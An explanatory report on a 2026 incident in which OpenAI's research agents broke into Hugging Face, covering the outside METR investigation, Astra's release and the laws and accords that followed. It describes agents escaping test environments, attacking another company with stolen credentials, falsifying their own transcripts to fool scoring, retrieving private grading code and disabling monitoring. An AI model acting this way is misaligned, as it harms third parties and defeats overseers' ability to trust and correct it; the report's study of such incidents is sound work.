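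Astra's delay has a weaker link to the break-in. The 2025 framework would have required extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model anyway, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown on that basis. OpenAI also told the White House about it voluntarily. Many of OpenAI's methods for training models to behave as intended were also in development well before July, according to its technical report, so the incident led the company to apply them more widely.

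The two-week training pause can be tied only partly to the break-in. In August OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the break-in and Astra, but in September it described the pause as a step taken after the break-in to strengthen its training systems. The pause covered some of Astra's training, so it would have served both purposes.

The causes were also probably less separate than OpenAI suggests. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that safety experts already saw the break-in as a sign of Critical capability. The technical report lends their view some support, since it concludes that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's definition of Critical. Yet on 7 August OpenAI still described GPT-5.6 Sol as High. OpenAI could argue that no single agent could have done what a large group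 did using passwords that other people had left exposed online. But if agents can form such groups without permission, a rating based on one agent at a time will understate the danger.

### How OpenAI released Astra

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Four days earlier, it had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

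OpenAI set different conditions for different users. A small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities first, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get a version that refuses more requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, so OpenAI added filters outside the model and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

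OpenAI also planned to monitor Astra's behaviour after release, much as it does internally. If the monitor flags a possible unauthorised action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it before the task can continue. For customers who connect to the model through their own software, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Paying customers will notice the interruptions more than they notice the checks working, so OpenAI will probably face steady pressure to relax the checks.

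OpenAI based one of its tests for Astra on the July incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed tempting targets around them to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI corrected the behaviour it had studied, but weaker evidence about how Astra would behave in situations nobody has thought to simulate. The September escape happened less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result.

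By mid-November OpenAI had released the model as GPT-6 Astra and followed it with an update, GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's delay gave outsiders a public example of OpenAI postponing a launch under its safety rules, which they had lacked after the ChatGPT update of 2025. The delay lasted weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when to end it.

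## Who investigated the Hugging Face incident, and on what terms

OpenAI controlled most of what outsiders could learn about the break-in. Hugging Face had its own logs and on 29 July 2026 published a technical account of the attack, but only OpenAI held the agents' written reasoning and the records of how they had escaped. OpenAI ran its own investigation under its Safety and Security Committee. According to its announcement that July, it used advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the agents had done on both companies' networks.

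It also invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined the review on contract to METR.

### The terms

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

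OpenAI chose the period the researchers examined, 26 June to 13 July. It told them that an agent first gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. METR had already proposed similar questions in a post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The answer could help OpenAI, since a flawed test is easier to replace than a model, but the question was fair because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test cannot be attacked in the way the instructions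 demand.

Everything else was out of scope. The researchers could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies. The scope excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

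The review therefore covered the agents' conduct but not the company's. Cruise's lawyers, by contrast, had a brief to examine the company's conduct but not the safety of its cars.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, and used it for the investigation. OpenAI therefore supplied the main tool as well as the evidence, although the free use was hardly a disguised payment.

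OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers' one protection was the report's opening statement that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI cut nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them describe the cut, they could have changed that statement so that readers knew something was missing. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

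### Six days on site

The original plan was for the researchers to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. They started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and part of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and the full board. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which together made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The researchers could not digest this much in the time left, and they wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

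On 3 August the investigators proposed using a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing data because assembling the rest would take much longer, but invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. On that visit they tested how complete their transcripts were by picking messages at random and looking in them for the agent that had written each one. They found the agent for three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts held about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

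OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and invited the researchers for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the researchers traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and tied six more to a likely author. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the board activity from 7 to 13 July.

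The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. The review would have missed this if it had ended on schedule. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing to both extensions, but it could have refused them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI eventually raised their usage limit tenfold to speed this up. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but its mistakes sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and it missed a large part of the data for one early chart. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

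Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reported their warning that depending on Sol could weaken the investigation, which Greenblatt half-jokingly called a "slop-vestigation". The researchers could not have read everything themselves in six days. A rival company's model would have avoided the conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to show it confidential records. OpenAI might have cross-checked Sol's work without sharing those records by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

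### What each report contained

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as an organiser and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others gave up their chance of passing the test so they could gather information for the group.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. A few held back from a particular step, and one refused to take part, but such doubts rarely changed what an agent did. None tried to alert a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that briefly considered it.

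At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 percent did so in small tests. They could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Their stated aim was to deceive the automated scoring, and the researchers found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. The tampering still matters because OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on records of what agents do. The agents showed no interest in falsifying the record of their reasoning, so it may be more dependable than the record of their actions for now.

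OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026) compared this 37-page report with the researchers' 91-page report in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and included no code or real examples of their messages, although its staff had shown some at a security conference three weeks earlier. The outside report described the instructions in general terms and quoted the agents directly, so readers could see some of the evidence that the agents had known they were breaking the rules.

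OpenAI's report covered subjects the researchers could not investigate, including the months before the attack and the warnings OpenAI's staff missed. But the researchers did not see the report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. The public account of why staff let the test continue on 27 June therefore depends on OpenAI and advisers it chose.

### The dispute over independence

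In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) praised the researchers and credited OpenAI for inviting them. But they objected that a company with personal, institutional and financial interests in the outcome "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, also criticised the limits on scope and OpenAI's power to redact.

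Their case grew stronger within two weeks, when other researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers thought OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents out, yet the company had apparently not disclosed the episode. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had given METR and Redwood any data about the German site and whether it had refused any of their requests.

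The discovery is consistent with the outside report, which warned that agents had also communicated elsewhere. But it shows a drawback of the narrow scope, since the researchers had agreed not to investigate some questions, including whether the July attack was part of a wider pattern.

METR argues in its defence that bringing in outsiders while the company is still investigating is very valuable. Wijk and colleagues found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They disclosed a conflict of interest in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

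That footnote is better evidence for the critics than any of the redactions. OpenAI could influence the report without suppressing a finding, because the researchers had the next invitation in mind as they wrote. Cotra herself argued after publication that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer for such reviews.

The findings are credible because most of them embarrass OpenAI and the researchers were frank about how they could be wrong. The terms were also better than in some earlier cases, since no outside review established the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts. But six days and conversations with nine researchers are modest compared with the Cruise inquiry, in which lawyers interviewed 88 people. If the report doesn't mention a problem, that is weak evidence that there was none.

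### What a full inquiry would need

METR published its recommendations for investigating AI incidents the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Investigators would establish what happened, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's fixes would address the cause.

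| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the three researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from a single week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
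| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is the most direct way to test an explanation, but it is expensive and intrusive because it requires retraining a model on altered data.

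OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but the public still has no independent account of why the model behaved as it did. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, a later inquiry could in principle run it under secure conditions.

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested publishing narrower findings first. AI companies may not wait that long to release new models. According to Blumenthal, GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, eight days after the two reports came out. He added that OpenAI had described the model as "less monitorable", and that safety researchers, including some who had worked on the Hugging Face review, feared its design would make similar investigations harder. The August review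 depended on agents that reasoned in readable text, so a model that did less of its reasoning that way would leave investigators with less evidence.

### Proposals for a public board

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, and a co-author want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. In an article quoted by Common Dreams, they proposed that it have the power to compel documents and testimony, staff able to examine the systems involved, and authority to work with outside experts such as METR. Their model is the NTSB, which investigated Uber's fatal crash. At a policy event reported on the institute's website, Arnold argued that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory incident reporting.

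Such a board would remove the main weakness of the August review. It could set its own dates and questions, ask about the company's decisions as well as the agents' behaviour, and publish without worrying about whether it would be invited back. Its staff would still face the same mass of transcripts, and would probably also need AI to read them.

An AI board might also be too slow. The NTSB published its report on the Tempe crash in 2019, the year after it happened. On that timetable, an AI board would often report on models that companies had already replaced. It could publish preliminary findings, as METR suggests, but might have to correct them later. The researchers' understanding changed substantially between their first visit and their third.

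A subpoena can produce documents, but it is harder to get honest explanations from a company that faces lawsuits. The August researchers also relied on OpenAI's staff to explain what the data meant. Keeping an AI board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, as the law does for the NTSB's, might produce better explanations, but it could hurt victims who needed the findings for their own cases. Jackson and Ford also warned that government control has pitfalls, and that there is no agreement on what regular outside monitoring should involve or how to enforce it.

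### What companies disclosed afterwards

AI companies had begun disclosing information voluntarily before the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and confidential information to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks.

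The Hugging Face disclosure led at least one competitor, Anthropic, to review its past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes this to a configuration mistake that left the models connected to the internet in a test environment run by another company. Anthropic reported the cases on 30 July and planned an independent review by METR.

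Outside testers reported further incidents. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to a congressional letter released by Rep. Casar's office, the institute had also caught agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol using real outside accounts and services without permission. The letter also mentioned a separate incident identified by Irregular, a firm that evaluates OpenAI's models.

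OpenAI later published short reports on individual cases. According to Fortune, it had published 19 by 16 October, most of them about events in May or June. In November, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, linked to one about the 19 July breach of OpenAI's own research systems, which METR's terms had excluded. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents had built on other agents' work to run commands on research computers, change test settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI, not an outside investigator, thus told the public about part of what the August review had left out.

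Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the series is complete. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged more than 80 incidents but disclosed only 27. No court has tested that claim yet, and differing definitions of an incident may explain part of the gap. But OpenAI currently decides what counts as an incident and what to publish. A reporting law with a fixed definition would at least let a regulator compare the number of incidents acknowledged with the number disclosed.

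### The October dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reported that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

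In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it.

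Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The two accounts could also both be partly true. Korbak's job was to pass confidential information to outsiders, and a manager and an employee can honestly disagree about what is allowed if the rules for that are imprecise.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make future reviews harder. The August researchers learned much of what they knew from talking to OpenAI's staff, and employees who saw METR's contact escorted from the building may be more careful about what they tell the next team. The three who were dismissed also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The dismissals did not end such access altogether, since outside assessments began in November.

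### Who checks METR

METR has access to some of the AI companies' most sensitive secrets, including unreleased models. On 31 August, five days after publishing its findings on OpenAI, it disclosed two security failures of its own. METR believes no sensitive information reached the attackers in either case (METR, 2026).

In March a METR researcher put an AI-written application online, and a flaw silently switched off its login check. Attackers stole a key to METR's account for public AI models and used up about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR's staff did not notice at first because they were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages. In May METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases, which mistakenly included some output from restricted models. Attackers who were already probing METR's systems tried that entry point but apparently did not find the flaw.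 An independent security researcher found it and told METR.

These failures show that an outside investigator can be a security risk, though they do not undermine METR's findings about OpenAI. That risk gives AI companies both a legitimate reason and a convenient excuse to limit what they share. A public board holding the same material would be an equally attractive target.

METR handled its failures much as OpenAI had handled the break-in. It investigated itself, had a consultant of its choice confirm the results, and decided what to publish and when. Several of the AI companies it works with read the account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes in response to their comments. It also hired a security lead, expanded its monitoring and separated its public services from its internal systems.

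## What governments did after the Hugging Face incident

No law required OpenAI to let outsiders study the break-in. Illinois now requires yearly outside audits of the largest frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general AI models), but its governor signed that law before the break-in. Several other measures that look like responses to the July 2026 break-in also came before it or grew out of bills from 2025.

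| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 2 June 2026 | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary testing before release |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 |
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
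| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 9 September 2026 | California's governor signs SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI |
| 3 December 2026 | The six companies agree dates for carrying out the accord |

### What developers already had to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

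The break-in may not have been a critical safety incident under California law. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if somebody dies or is injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law sets the threshold for that at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Some of the July agents falsified their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found that they did so mostly to fool the automated scoring. OpenAI could therefore have made a respectable argument that it did not have to report an attack by hundreds of agents on another company.

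New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline helps only with events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. It also doesn't prevent incomplete reports like Cruise's, which was filed on time but left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

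### The June executive order

Trump's order of 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats. The National Security Agency runs a classified process for measuring what the models can do. The order bars agencies from demanding licences, permits or code audits before release.

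The immediate cause of the order seems to have been another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed officials with its ability to find software flaws. Several contributors to *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, a collection of expert reactions by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, make this connection. They disagreed about what a voluntary scheme could achieve. Tess deBlanc-Knowles thought a developer could easily rush a model to market instead of waiting. Kit Conklin preferred the scheme to licensing because he feared licensing would make the United States lose its lead over China. Raul Brens noted that Washington had needed about two months to coordinate its response to Mythos, which suggests 30 days may be too short.

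The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models was an early trial of this approach. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that, at the administration's request, OpenAI restricted the models to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, ran extra safety tests. When OpenAI released the models in July, a White House official emphasised that "no such permission is required or granted".

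None of this made the break-in less likely, because a pre-release review doesn't cover tests run without the public safeguards or a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

Outsiders can't tell whether the break-in changed the scheme, because the White House kept the details private. By late July it had sent draft standards to the leading companies but had published nothing. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from left and right were still asking for the framework in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had gone to court to get it. The testing office had also lost its director in July, who had been in the job for three months.

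### Illinois: the first compulsory audits

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. That was five days before OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers and 15 days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the incident cannot have influenced the law. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the bill.

SB 315 largely copies SB 53 but adds an annual audit by an outside firm, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report, which the attorney general and the state's emergency management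 agency can read in full. The developer publishes a high-level summary. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The Illinois law requires each developer's safety framework to cover risks from using models internally, so an auditor could in principle examine a test like the one in July. But the auditor would mostly be checking whether the company had followed a framework it wrote itself. An auditor in June 2026 might have found OpenAI substantially compliant, because its framework did not require safeguards against misbehaviour by a model that few staff used. The law seems to let auditors examine internal controls closely enough to notice that nobody was monitoring the cyber tests, and an audit that did so would have been more useful.

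### California: auditors before audits

California had tried several times to require audits. An early version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed this requirement, and they also cut audit requirements from bills on health care and companion chatbots. The trade associations opposing AB 1405 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", without standard procedures, professional rules or enough resources for such complex work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

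California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September that begin to build a system of independent AI assessment. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for designating "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028. An applicant has to show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and explain the measurements and methods it would use. The law lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work, has a serious conflict of interest or suffers lapses in cybersecurity.

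AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to LaCasse, unregistered firms will not be able to offer, sell or conduct the audits that AB 1405 covers. CIO Dive reported that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a verification organisation. The organisations must report annually to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, governance and funding, but not on what they found at particular companies. An organisation's first report is due no sooner than a year after its designation. Illinois will require audits about a year before California has to have its register ready, so the firms that do the first Illinois audits may establish many of the profession's practices before California can put them in writing.

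### What the break-in changed in California

Both California bills date from 2025, so the break-in did not prompt them. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 on 21 February 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version, which show how much the bill changed before it passed.

| Version | Who would oversee the outside reviewers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
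|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The attorney general, who would approve private bodies to certify AI models | Courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission on AI standards and safety | No presumption |
| June 2026 | A seven-member commission, which would also write minimum and advanced safety standards | Failing a standard would not by itself make a company liable |
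| September 2026 (final) | The Government Operations Agency, with no commission | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

The largest change to the bill in the summer of 2026 weakened it by removing the seven-member commission. The commission was still in the bill when an Assembly committee heard it on 1 July, but was gone by the final vote on 30 August. Legislators may have removed it before or after OpenAI's disclosure. Either way, the removal looks much more like a concession to objections such as the California Chamber of Commerce's than a response to a cyberattack. The Chamber had argued that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for every industry.

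One smaller addition fits the events of July better. The June version listed several reasons for suspending an auditor, and the final law added cybersecurity to them. METR's own security failures cannot be the reason for the change, because METR disclosed them on 31 August, the day after the final vote. The Hugging Face break-in could be, though legislators had many other reasons that year to worry about who would hold AI companies' secrets.

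Support in the Senate also grew, from a 31–7 vote on the January version to 37–0 on the final one. Some senators may have changed their minds after a summer of incidents, but the final bill also cost companies less. The legislative calendar can also explain the timing, since California's two-year session ended on 31 August and any unfinished bill would have died. AB 1405 was at greater risk because on 1 July it was on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost money, which many bills never leave.

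In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Sen. Jerry McNerney justified the law by citing news from that same week about the dangers of powerful AI agents. The incidents gave him a good argument for a bill he had been promoting for 18 months. They may have helped both bills become law, but there is no sign that they made either one significantly stronger.

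### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. The document is two pages long and describes four layers of control:

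1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

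The wording about hacking almost certainly comes from that summer's events. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. Outside auditing was a more familiar idea, since Illinois had already passed its law and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in June for compulsory testing and auditing like aviation's. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the administration was considering an independent regulator like the one that American stockbrokers fund to police themselves. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the day before, but nobody yet knew of OpenAI's role.

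The accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also had no dates for two months, until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is softer. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

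Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal, so each company may end up choosing both the auditor and the test. The Illinois law leaves companies some of the same discretion but specifies more of the practical details.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit | An audit every year from 2028 |
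| What the auditor checks against | Not specified beyond each company's own control standards | The law's requirements, including the developer's published framework |
| Access | Not specified | All materials reasonably necessary |
| Publication | Not specified | A summary for the public and the full report for two state agencies |

The accord's advantage is that, if the companies keep to its dates, outside auditors will be at work a year or more before Illinois requires them. The audits would cover Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as the two companies whose agents had caused the most concern. Auditors who start early could also develop the methods that the trade associations complained were missing. But a company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow brief, publish nothing and still say it had met the deadline.

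### Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. He introduced it on 21 July, the day of the disclosure, so he must have drafted it beforehand. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained a similar requirement.

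The most detailed proposal also began before the break-in. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire a verification organisation twice a year and give it access to unredacted material, records and staff. The federal testing office would license and discipline these organisations and refer problems to the attorney general. In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, with four co-sponsors from both parties. This resembles Kingdon's account of how laws get made, in which a solution already exists when the problem arises.

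Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the break-in, with answers due by 1 October, though a letter alone does not compel the company to answer. He called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and planned an investigation by a Senate subcommittee, which could obtain documents that METR's reviewers never saw.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were meanwhile negotiating a safety bill that both parties might support. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. If so, his resignation did more to start the most promising talks in Congress than the cyberattack by hundreds of agents did. But the effects of the two are hard to separate, because a warning about losing control of AI is easier to believe two months after a company lost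 control of AI agents.

On 9 September, OpenAI also urged congressional offices to "act now" on basic federal safety legislation. The company had reasons beyond safety. It has long pressed for the states to adopt a common baseline, and a national law might spare it from following different rules in each state.

None of these efforts had become law by the November elections, in which Democrats won both houses. Bills not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. House Democrats had been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, and they will soon have the votes to create it. Some of their members may resist, because a new committee would take work from the committees they already sit on.

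### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company in San Francisco under existing state law. The cover page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53, which California had passed specifically for frontier AI. One likely reason is that SB 53 offers the attorney general only fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

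The unfair competition claim treats OpenAI's statements about safety as promises to the public. According to the complaint, the company said it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but it did not follow its own policies and continued despite signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, companies could face penalties for misleading safety commitments that no law had required them to make, and the signatories of the White House accord would have to be more careful about what they announce.

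A public nuisance is something that interferes with the rights of the whole community, such as a polluted river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing puts anyone with a connected computer at risk. California courts have accepted broad versions of this theory, notably against lead paint makers, who settled in 2019 for $305 million. But a state judge rejected it in a case against opioid manufacturers in 2021. OpenAI can argue that no nuisance remains for a court to stop because it has fixed the faults behind the break-in. The September escape makes that harder to argue, and so does OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

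The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's technical report is probably the best evidence for this, since it sets out the warnings that staff missed. By publishing it, OpenAI made itself easier to sue. NTSB reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages, but an AI company's honest account of its own mistakes has no similar protection, which may discourage other developers from publishing one.

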